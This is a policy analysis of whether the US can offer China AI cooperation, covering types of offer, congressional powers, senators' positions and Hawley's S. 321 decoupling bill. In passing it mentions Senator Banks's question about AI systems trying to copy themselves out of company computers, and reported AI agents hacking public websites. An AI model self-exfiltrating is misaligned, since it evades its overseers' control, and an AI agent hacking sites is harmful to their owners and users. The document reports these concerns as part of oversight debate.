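# Congress, public opinion and the room for US offers to cooperate with China on AI

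## What an offer to cooperate on AI would contain and who could stop it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government sees it as a source of military and economic strength. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. The two governments have also talked about AI since 2024, most recently in the SI Dialogue, a series of talks that President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up in September 2026. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Some American senators and researchers want the United States to offer China much more than talks.

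A president can open a negotiation alone, but carrying out the result often takes money, licences or new law. Congress has a say in those, as do the voters who elect both Congress and the president. How much say they have depends on what the offer contains. An emergency phone line and a jointly run laboratory are both forms of cooperation, but they would require the United States to give up very different things and could face opposition from different parts of the American government.

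### Five kinds of offer

The smallest offer is regular talks or a channel for warning the other side of an AI incident. The September summit produced both. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would then have to tell the other. The United States gives up little beyond officials' time, though it may have to admit that an American system has gone wrong. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American proposal for the channel did not address chip export controls.

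Shared safety work means exchanging methods for testing and securing models without handing over models or chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges still give away knowledge, and how much depends on the work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks. Joint research could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere. It could help the rival more than it helps the country that shares. It could expose secrets, since a joint study of AI-driven cyberattacks might require a government to describe its own networks in detail. And it could give the rival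 an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues judged that written protocols, and research on ways to verify claims about AI systems, would be easier for rivals to share than infrastructure or joint evaluations of models. On that view, Bessent's exchange is fairly safe while the two sides trade written procedures, but riskier if they start testing models together. As a precedent, the paper cites the US decision in the early 1960s to give the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

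Under mutual limits, both countries would restrict or pause some AI development, with checks on compliance. Shortly before the September summit, seventeen Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking him to seek common rules for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause in developing it (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's press release on the letter, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, describes the request as one for a formal agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) went further in a post that month, calling for a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

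*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a full agreement and shows what the checks could look like. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The agreement would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and would require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP up to that ceiling. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the ceiling by early 2025, according to the paper's figures. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and send inspectors into data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The agreement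 would also ban some research on better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed deal the United States would cede its technological lead and forgo some useful AI, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. They consider this better than a race to superintelligence, though they also wrote that the political will for such a deal did not exist. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second, so Washington must be ready to threaten to restrict trade severely. If that is right, an American president cannot easily promise voters both a deal and a permanent lead.

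One existing agreement partly fits this description. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent mentioned no way for either side to check the other's compliance, and without one the agreement is closer to a joint declaration.

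Technology sharing gives the other side access to advanced chips, models or know-how. Some already happens through ordinary trade. AsiaOne reported that a Chinese company with a licence may buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, but nothing more advanced. Each sale slightly reduces the American lead in computing power, although Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China tries to develop its own chips. Sharing could also be offered in exchange for something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American AI system can do almost all remote work and China threatens war if development continues. In the scenario, Washington agrees to slow down and let China monitor it, and China might also receive the previous generation of AI models or a direct share of the economic gains.

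Joint control would place some AI development under an institution that both countries govern. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close with its Executive Council, which would run the agreement and would initially have only the United States and China as members. That council would mainly administer restrictions. A joint laboratory that built advanced systems would go further. With either one, the United States would lose the right to decide alone what American companies may build, which none of the smaller offers would take away entirely.

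### What Congress can do about an offer

The president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. If all 100 vote, 67 must be in favour, so 34 can block it. The seventeen senators who wrote to Trump are 50 short of the number needed for a treaty like the one Sanders wants. Presidents can often avoid this vote by concluding an executive agreement, which does not go to the Senate as a treaty, but they cannot use one to do what a statute forbids.

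Congress can also pass a law that forbids an offer, attaches conditions to it or orders the administration to make it, but this is hard to do. A committee may rewrite the bill and usually lets it die. A bill that survives must pass both chambers by majority vote with the same text, and in the Senate it generally needs 60 votes to end debate first. If the president vetoes it, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of each chamber. A president who wants to keep an unpopular China policy therefore needs only 34 senators or 146 House members to sustain a veto.

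Members get around much of this difficulty with the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that fiscal 2025 was the 64th year in a row for which Congress passed one. Few other bills are so sure to pass, so members attach measures that might never get a vote of their own, including some that fall under committees with no responsibility for defence. A president who objected to one clause on AI chips would have to veto the whole bill, and Congress could override the veto, as it did when Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 act over other matters.

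The NDAA sets policy and authorises programmes, but separate spending laws provide the money. Congress can also add a funding rider to those laws, a clause that forbids using the money for a stated purpose. A rider could stop a department from paying for meetings with Chinese officials or for joint research. It generally expires with the spending law, so its supporters have to get it passed again each year. But a rider is harder to veto than most bills, because a president who vetoes a spending bill risks shutting down part of the government.

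The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips may be licensed for export to China, using powers that Congress delegated to the executive branch. Congress can take some of those powers back. It can limit by law how powerful a chip officials may license, or it can require the department to send proposed licences to Congress for review. Review alone is weaker, because the president could normally veto a resolution to block a licence.

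Hearings cannot stop a deal by themselves. Committees can call officials and company executives to testify, demand documents and keep an embarrassing deal in the news. Senators can also delay the president's nominees while they wait for answers. All this uses up time and goodwill that an administration may want for something else.

These powers affect the five kinds of offer unevenly. A phone line needs no licence and hardly any money, so Congress would have to pass a rider or a specific law to prevent it. Shared safety work is easier to block because it needs funding for staff, travel and perhaps laboratories. Technology sharing would be subject to export licensing. Mutual limits on private companies would be difficult to carry out at home without new law, since a president's promise to Xi does not by itself give anyone the power to inspect an American data centre or cap what a company trains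 there. Joint control would probably need both legislation and funding, and many senators would insist on a treaty.

### Three meanings of "limit"

People who say that Congress limits what a president can offer China may mean that a statute forbids an offer the president would otherwise make despite the political damage. They may instead mean that the offer is lawful but would lead to lost votes on other bills, stalled nominees, damaging hearings or a new law permanently banning such offers. But if the president does not want to make the offer anyway, opposition in Congress may not explain why it isn't made.

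A president's reluctance to make an offer can disappear overnight if the president has a change of mind or a new one takes office. The political damage from making an offer can shrink if members of the president's party go along or the public stops caring. A legal bar stays until Congress repeals it, unless the law itself contains a waiver.

Legal bars and political pressure have to be identified from different evidence. The evidence for a legal bar is the text of the statute, including its exceptions and expiry date, and the conduct of the administration's lawyers. If officials ask Congress to amend a law, or redesign an offer to comply with it, they believe it binds them. The evidence for political pressure is how the administration behaves and what happens to it afterwards. It might draft an offer and cut it down after senators object, or go ahead and then lose something it wanted. If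 offers change when control of Congress changes, while the president and the rest of the relationship with China stay the same, Congress was probably part of the reason.

A president's own preference is clearest when Congress applies no pressure or pushes the other way. In September 2026 the seventeen senators were asking for guardrails on AI. Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. Those senators were not holding him back. Other members of Congress may have wanted him to refuse, but the reason he gave was his own and would have been enough without them.

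The reason for the H200 ceiling is harder to classify. Bessent credited the ceiling on chip sales to a "very firm line" by Trump, and the administration could raise it without a vote because the Commerce Department administers it. That suggests the ceiling reflects the administration's preference. But the department tightened its rules again in mid-November 2026, during a political scandal at Nvidia that gave the administration a reason to act before Congress did. Outsiders can't tell whether a president made no offer because he expected a fight or because he never wanted to make one. Memoirs, leaked drafts and testimony sometimes settle the matter years later, but until then many such cases should be labeled "unclear". If Congress wrote the H200 ceiling into the NDAA, it would become a legal bar, whatever the original reason for it.

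Speeches and letters show which positions members of Congress will take in public, but they require little commitment. A senator can sign a letter supporting a pause without having voted to close anything in their own state. Votes show more commitment, but a recorded vote on a single clause about chips reveals far more about a member's view of that clause than a vote for the final NDAA, which covers the whole year's defence policy.

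Polls measure attitudes in response to particular wording, among people who may not have thought about AI and China before. They cannot show that anyone would change their vote over the issue. Experiments can show whether a message changes people's answers, because researchers assign different messages to groups at random and compare the responses, but the effect may not last beyond the survey. Past talks with Beijing show what Congress tolerated, but so far that evidence is mostly about contact, with a little shared safety work. A Congress that accepted a phone line might still fight hard over inspectors in American data centres.

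## How members of Congress talk about AI and China

In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Republican Ted Cruz, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". That same month the House voted to bar US states from regulating AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how supporters of this moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose an AI arms race to China. The moratorium never became law, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, takes credit for halting it. The hearing title and the warning are both examples of race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win.

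Democrats also talked about winning, but mostly in connection with chips. In May 2025 eight Democratic senators criticized the Trump administration's AI deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They wrote that export controls had helped "ensure the United States wins the AI race", according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE Saudis* (2025). In November 2025 the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Tom Cotton backed a resolution on keeping American "primacy in artificial intelligence" and denying China the chips to challenge it, as Roll Call reported in *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026) describes the same agreement between the parties at a hearing in June 2026.

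Members of both parties want the United States to stay ahead, but they draw opposite conclusions about policy. Backers of the moratorium thought that state rules would hold American companies back, while Democrats thought that chip sales would help China catch up. Industry lobbyists countered in September 2026 that bills restricting chip exports would hand AI supremacy to America's competitors, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Even the senators who asked Trump that month for an agreement with Xi wrote about protecting "American safety and leadership in AI". Knowing that a senator wants to win the race therefore gives a president very little idea of which offers to China that senator would tolerate.

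A few hearings and letters also aren't enough to establish how much of the talk about AI in Congress takes this form. That would require counting both the race language in hearings and floor speeches and the times members discuss AI without mentioning China. In November 2026, for example, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland about the contest for majority leader. His letter asked for a "day-one plan" to regulate AI and warned of war, blackouts and terrorism, but did not mention China (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

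### Seventeen senators ask for guardrails

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi in Washington, Van Hollen and sixteen other Democrats sent Trump their letter supporting talks on AI "at the highest level". They mostly proposed topics for the two governments to negotiate, namely standards for developing and testing advanced models, oversight of those models, and human control over autonomous systems, especially in the military. The Senate Commerce Committee quoted them as also wanting "technological verification", meaning technical ways to check that each side is keeping its word.

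The senators cited nuclear arms control as their precedent. They wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on ways to check compliance despite their hostility, and that AI deserved the same detailed technical work. In saying so, they conceded that much of the work on checking an AI agreement remains to be done.

They were more tentative about a pause. IANS reported that they asked Trump to consider one as part of an effort to keep AI from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a Politico report, said they asked for a mutual slowdown or even a temporary pause.

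The signers thought existing safeguards were too weak in both countries. The American scheme for testing advanced models before release was voluntary, and they were unsure how consistently China applied its own testing and registration rules. But they did not want stronger American rules to wait for a deal with Beijing. They wrote that Congress and the companies should keep working on safeguards at home while the governments negotiate.

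Trump had already publicly rejected much of this. In a speech to the United Nations shortly before the letter, he opposed a global body to govern AI and said the United States was ahead and that he would not stifle the technology, according to Enikos. With the midterm elections six weeks away, the signers were unlikely to have to defend an actual treaty to voters.

Five days earlier, 29 House Democrats had asked for something smaller in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They proposed shared standards and "red lines", a permanent crisis channel, work on keeping dangerous AI abilities from spreading to third parties, and discussions between American and Chinese researchers. They wrote that talks should be "focused and practical", according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy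 with China* (2026). One signer, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, also wrote her own letter asking Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules, Gold (2026) reported in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*.

Some Republicans support offers of that size. On the day of the summit, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a group of House members from both parties, published its own letter to Trump. The caucus's leaders, Democrat Tom Suozzi and Republican Brian Fitzpatrick, and its AI working group called for stronger coordination with China on testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Republican senators may have stayed off Van Hollen's letter because of the pause, or because a Democrat had organised it just before an election, but we can't tell which from the letters alone.

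### Wanting both talks and chip controls

On the day Van Hollen's letter went out, Schumer held a press conference with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Andy Kim of New Jersey to accuse Trump of being too generous to China. "Trump is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race," Schumer said. Warren wanted Congress to set AI export policy by law, and said Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, should be "nowhere near the negotiating table".

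A White House spokesman replied that Democrats had stood by while the Biden administration let critical technology flow abroad, and that Trump's export controls were the strictest in modern history. Roll Call reported that sales of the H200 chip in China had brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the dispute was at least as much about what Trump might concede next as about chips already in China.

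Warren had also signed Van Hollen's letter, and at least four of its seventeen signers, including her, wanted both to negotiate with China about AI and to keep American technology away from it. IANS named Van Hollen, Warren, Cantwell, Ben Ray Luján and Tammy Duckworth among the signers. Van Hollen, Warren and Luján also joined Schumer and Kim in urging Trump to restore export controls he had suspended during trade talks, according to the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*. Duckworth, Schumer and Kim signed a July 2025 statement warning that Trump was risking America's "technological advantage" to get a meeting with Xi, Fox News reported. In May 2026, before Trump went to Beijing, Duckworth and fifteen other senators, including Cruz and Kim, backed a resolution urging a tough line on China (Office of Senator Coons, 2026).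 Nine of the sixteen were Republicans.

These positions are compatible. Chip controls limit what China can buy, while an AI agreement would limit what both countries may do with the technology they have. A senator might see the controls as insurance in case talks fail, or as a way to push Beijing into a deal, which is close to Salib's argument about threatening trade. The same senators can also support summits in general and still criticize a particular one. After Trump's Beijing meeting with Xi, Senate Foreign Relations Democrats, including Van Hollen and Duckworth, called dialogue with China "important to maintain" but complained that Trump had advanced no goal that mattered to Americans.

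Beijing may not agree to keep limits on AI separate from chip exports. The Chinese government has said that the chip bills and similar measures would severely undermine the international trade order, and its negotiators could ask for chips in return for limits on AI. If a president agreed to that exchange, some of the senators who had asked for a deal would probably oppose it. These senators leave room for regular talks, shared safety work and perhaps mutual limits, but hardly any for sharing technology.

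Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan took both positions further in December 2026. She called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). An American pause would give Chinese companies time to catch up, but cutting off chips would slow them down, so her proposals make some sense together even without an agreement with Beijing. Slotkin also wants a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety, modelled on the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. Nineteen months earlier, she had signed the Democratic letter about winning the AI race.

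### Where Republicans differ

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana is a China hawk, meaning he would rather confront or restrict China than accommodate it. He is also worried about AI itself. In May 2026, during Trump's talks with the Chinese, he wrote to five senior officials about Mythos, an AI model with advanced hacking abilities from the American company Anthropic. In the letter, published in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), he wrote that there were "unresolved questions" about whether people can keep powerful AI under control. He asked whether companies should have to tell the government if, for example, an AI system tried to copy itself out of their computers.

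But Banks also wants America to be the first to build AI that is better than people at AI research, because such systems could rapidly improve themselves. Hickenlooper wants Congress to consider banning such self-improvement. If a president offered China a mutual ban on it, Hickenlooper might well be interested, but Banks would probably think the president was giving up the most important part of the race.

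Banks thought it "wholly appropriate" for Trump to discuss AI with the Chinese. But he called an AI "grand bargain" naive because the Chinese Communist Party has a long history of breaking its commitments. He added that compliance would be harder to monitor than under nuclear agreements, which America's adversaries had often violated anyway.

He proposed a test for choosing what to discuss. If the United States would want to adopt a policy for its own security even knowing that China might cheat, it is worth asking China to do the same. For example, if Washington had decided to keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons whatever China did, it would lose nothing by asking Beijing for a matching promise. A pause in AI development would fail the test, at least for anyone who shares Banks's view of the race, because America could lose its lead while China secretly carried on. A channel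 for reporting incidents would probably pass, provided that Washington could decide what to reveal.

Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote a bill to cut off American AI research and trade from China, but he also wants the federal government to assess and monitor AI systems. In September 2026 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to set up a federal programme to do this. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, pointing to recent cases of AI agents hacking public websites (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

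That request doesn't commit Hawley to testing models together with China. But under Banks's test, if America adopted mandatory testing for its own reasons, it could naturally ask China to match it. A domestic safety bill could therefore make room for an offer to China, even if some of its supporters oppose any dealings with Beijing.

Solender described other bipartisan efforts. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran want AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have a broader bill to regulate AI. Republican leaders were less keen. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before leaving for a six-week recess. Trump went further, writing in a post that the idea of AI taking over the world was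 a "HOAX" and that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI.

Other Republicans are more worried about customers choosing Chinese AI. On 20 November 2026, hours after Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, House committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (Select Committee on China) asked him to support cheaper American models. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

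Garbarino and Moolenaar warned that Beijing was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology. They wanted Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct government agencies to use their products. In an August letter, Democratic senators had already warned that unpredictable American restrictions on advanced models could make Chinese ones look cheaper and easier to get (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). These concerns don't rule out talks with Xi, but a deal that stopped American companies from releasing open-weight models and left Chinese ones on the market would have critics in both parties.

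### Whether the race is real

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people. In their view, the United States might lose such a race, the rivalry might start a war, and humans might lose control of AI. If China is not yet racing, an American push for AGI could also persuade it to start.

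Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether dropping safety rules would make a country more secure even if there were a real AI arms race. It would do so only if a lead lasted, the rules slowed companies down a lot, and the extra speed improved security more than weaker oversight reduced it. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are wrong. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, he writes, and clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. Weaker oversight would also make it easier for other countries and small groups to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He believes the idea survives because it suits companies that want less regulation and politicians who want a simple story.

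The nine-to-two figure is decent evidence that an American lead does not last long. But hawks can also cite it, since a close rival is a reason to move faster on AI. The gap also narrowed while American chip controls were in force. The controls may not work well, or China might have closed the gap even sooner without them. Five senior Senate Democrats, including Schumer and Warren, argued that the controls worked, writing in July 2025 that limits on leading-edge chips had been "the defining barrier" to China reaching parity in AI, according to Axios' *Democrats denounce AI chip sales to China* (2025).

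Hawks cite spying as evidence of China's intentions. In April 2026 Banks and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, wrote to nine AI companies about mounting evidence of state-backed Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Banks, 2026, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*). Espionage shows that Beijing wants American AI technology, but not that it is racing to superintelligence, because a country that only wanted better products or a stronger army would also have reason to steal.

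The better hawkish argument doesn't depend on what China wants today. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a view it calls the dominance doctrine. Its believers expect that once AI can do AI research, even a small lead will grow by itself until nobody can catch up. The leader could then develop weapons good enough to disarm every rival easily. If this is right, Washington would be reckless to bet on Beijing staying uninterested, because Beijing could change its mind.

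Some critics of the race accept part of this. Amadori and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds it plausible that AI will at some point allow whoever is ahead to keep the advantage indefinitely, even though the title of his paper calls the race "the most dangerous fiction". There is still disagreement about whether that point is near, whether China is trying to reach it, and whether the winner could control what it had built. The dominance doctrine rests on the assumption that the winner could. Banks doesn't make that assumption, which weakens his case for getting there first, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control.

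Suspicion makes this harder to settle. PBS News noted in *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) that each country sees the other as the problem. If China has little interest in superintelligence, it might give up fairly little by agreeing to limits, but American senators would still want proof that it was keeping to them. Van Hollen's group thinks technical work can provide that proof. Banks doubts it, and better verification methods might be more likely to change his mind than another argument about whether there is a race.

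### From speeches to votes

Members have acted on what they say about chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42-0 for a bill that would require exporters to track the location of advanced chips, according to Roll Call. In the September letters about talks with China, members only asked the administration to act.

Members' statements are also a poor guide to what reaches the floor. Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for a vote because their leaders had not given them one, and a bill can have plenty of support and never get a vote, so the choice of leaders matters. Hickenlooper wrote to two Democrats about the majority leader's job: Schumer, who led the press conference on chips, and Van Hollen, who led the letter on guardrails. Both want to keep advanced chips from China, but a Senate under Van Hollen might spend more time on an agreement.

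Members' statements are most useful for predicting their reactions when they give reasons that apply to offers nobody has made yet. An administration can use Banks's test to get a fair idea of how he would react to a pause or an incident channel. A senator who only talks about winning the race could support or oppose either one.

Who is president also matters. The seventeen Democrats were writing to a Republican who had already said no, and a Democratic president who reached an actual agreement would ask much more of them. Republicans who kept quiet about Trump's talks with Xi might attack the same talks under a Democrat.

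## Bills to cut American AI research and trade off from China

On 29 January 2025 Josh Hawley introduced a bill to end almost all American AI trade and research with China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that rivalled OpenAI's best, and American technology stocks had plunged. Hawley argued in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that money and data that flow into Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States".

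His bill, S. 321, attempts to decouple the two countries' AI sectors, which means cutting the trade, investment, research and staff ties between them. The chip bills before Congress, such as the AI Overwatch Act, deal with hardware, while S. 321 would also stop Americans from doing research with Chinese scientists. The Senate never voted on it, but Congress has since passed milder versions of some of its ideas.

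### What S. 321 would ban

The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) defines AI so broadly that it covers most software. It takes an older legal definition and adds any automated system that uses computation to "determine outcomes", "make or aid decisions" or "collect data or observations". This would probably include a spreadsheet that calculates a budget.

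The definition of a Chinese "entity of concern" is nearly as broad. It covers every university, research institution and company organised under Chinese law. It also covers companies with their headquarters, main place of business or main stock listing in China, and every part of the Chinese government, the Communist Party and the army. Hong Kong and Macau count as China. S. 321 doesn't use a list of organisations that officials consider dangerous, as American restrictions often do, so it would treat a cancer institute in Hong Kong the same way as an army laboratory.

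| Ban | Start | Maximum criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Importing AI technology from China or exporting it there | 180 days after enactment | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Doing AI research in China or with a Chinese entity, or passing research information to or from one | On enactment | A fine of $100 million for an organisation or $1 million for a person, plus loss of federal contracts and grants |
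| Owning part of certain Chinese AI entities, or lending to them | One year after enactment | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |

The investment ban is narrower than the other two, covering only Chinese entities that work on AI and also support military use of civilian technology, help develop surveillance or play a part in human rights abuses. The research ban would carry no prison term, but the government could sue violators for three times its losses. A permanent resident who broke the ban could face deportation, because the bill would add the offence to the aggravated felonies in immigration law.

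The research ban binds "United States persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and American companies, universities and research institutions. The bill defines "Federal agency" separately and uses the term only in provisions that take away contracts and grants awarded by agencies. The Commerce Department itself is therefore probably free to work with China. But its scientists are mostly American citizens, and the bill has no exception for official duties. The Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute them for work the president had ordered, although a later administration might. The Wolf Amendment, by contrast, is a spending rider that restricts a government agency, limiting what NASA may spend on dealings with China.

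### Whether downloading DeepSeek would be a crime

404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* and TechSpot both reported that anyone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison under Senator Hawley's bill. The bill does not mention downloading. The claim depends on the bill's import ban, which covers AI technology developed in China, including software, and uses the penalties in export control law.

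The bill adopts an existing legal definition of "export" but doesn't define "importation", so a court would have to decide whether a download counts. If it does, someone who downloaded DeepSeek's model from a server in China could go to prison, but only if the violation was "willful", which in criminal law usually means that the person knew the conduct was illegal. A download from a server already in the United States would be harder to call an import, and the import ban doesn't cover running a model that is already on a laptop. The headline is a reasonable reading of the bill for some downloads, but many ordinary users would probably be safe.

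Journalists wrote less about the ban on passing information about AI research directly "to or from" a Chinese entity. An American who asked for and received unpublished results from a professor in Shanghai could be fined up to $1 million.

### A joint safety test under S. 321

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could lead to shared safety work. For example, the US government might ask an American AI laboratory to work with a Chinese university to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

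The laboratory is a United States person and the university is an entity of concern. Section 2742(a)(4), which the bill would add to the federal criminal code, would forbid AI research or development "in collaboration with" such an entity. This almost certainly covers the project, though the laboratory could argue that it was building a test of AI rather than AI. The test would itself be software that collects observations, which the bill counts as AI, and making a new product or process counts as development.

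Sending results to the university would also break the ban on passing research information. Once the trade bans took effect, sending the test software to China could break the export ban, and receiving the Chinese half could break the import ban. The laboratory's staff could then face prison.

The bill has no waiver for safety, national security or work that the government requested. Its clause on civil penalties for trade mentions licences, but the bill doesn't explain who could get one, and a licence wouldn't apply to the research ban anyway. A president could promise not to prosecute, but the laboratory would still be breaking the law, and its lawyers would worry about prosecution under the next president. To remove that risk, the administration would need Congress to change the law.

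S. 321 would still mostly allow a channel for warning about AI incidents, since officials can report an accident without doing research together. But a company that gave the Chinese side a detailed technical explanation would be taking a risk. The bill would make technology sharing and joint laboratories illegal. The two governments could still promise each other to pause development, but checking that promise would be more difficult, because inspectors might need to send monitoring equipment to China or exchange technical information with Chinese laboratories.

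### Who would lose more from a break

Gupta and Reddie (2025), of the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill would hurt the United States more than it helped. They point out that PyTorch, the most popular software library for building neural networks, contains code from engineers at Chinese organisations, as do many of the other free tools that American AI companies use. Under the import ban, a company would have to find out which parts came from China, though even the US government struggles to trace where its software comes from.

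Gupta and Reddie believe that the export ban would cover code that an American researcher published and a Chinese company downloaded. American policy has long exempted basic research meant for publication from such controls, but S. 321 has no such exemption. Gupta and Reddie also doubt that the small teams at the Justice and Commerce departments could enforce the bill.

They report that 19 per cent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author while only 10 per cent of Chinese ones have an American co-author, and they infer that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. That doesn't follow, because every joint paper counts in both figures. If the figures cover the same journals and conferences, the gap only means that China publishes about twice as many papers. The 19 per cent figure still shows how much American research the ban would disrupt.

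Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected to the bill on principle, telling 404 Media that it attacked "the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China on AI.

Hawley's supporters could reply that China gains more from these ties because it is behind. DeepSeek's success suggests that Chinese companies learn quickly from American work. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. But a ban on joint research would do little to stop people who are already using false accounts, and cutting ties might push China to improve its own tools faster. Gupta and Reddie cite MindSpore, a mostly Chinese alternative to PyTorch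 that seemed to be progressing at a similar rate.

Gupta and Reddie predicted that S. 321 would not pass without heavy changes. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists Hawley as the only sponsor and shows no amendment or other action after the Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, which Hawley's party controlled. The text still has mistakes that a committee would normally fix, such as a clause covering "tenor" processing units, which presumably means the tensor processing units that Google designs for AI.

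### Chinese models in government

Proposals to keep Chinese AI off government computers have had much more support. In June 2025 members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in both chambers. SecurityWeek named its sponsors as Democrat Ritchie Torres and Republican Darin LaHood in the House, and Democrat Gary Peters and Republican Rick Scott in the Senate. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House's China committee, also backed it.

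The No Adversarial AI Act would have a federal council keep a list of AI systems from hostile countries, which agencies could not buy or use. A company could get off the list by proving it did not use such technology, according to SC Media's *Federal ban on adversarial AI sought by new bipartisan House bill*. The Tribune's *US lawmakers unveil Bipartisan 'No Adversarial AI Act' to block Chinese-Controlled AI* reported exceptions for research, testing and national security, so American officials could still test a Chinese model, even together with Chinese scientists. The bill would block hardly any of the five kinds of offer, perhaps only a deal in which Washington agreed to use Chinese AI. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) shows the House version still in the Oversight Committee.

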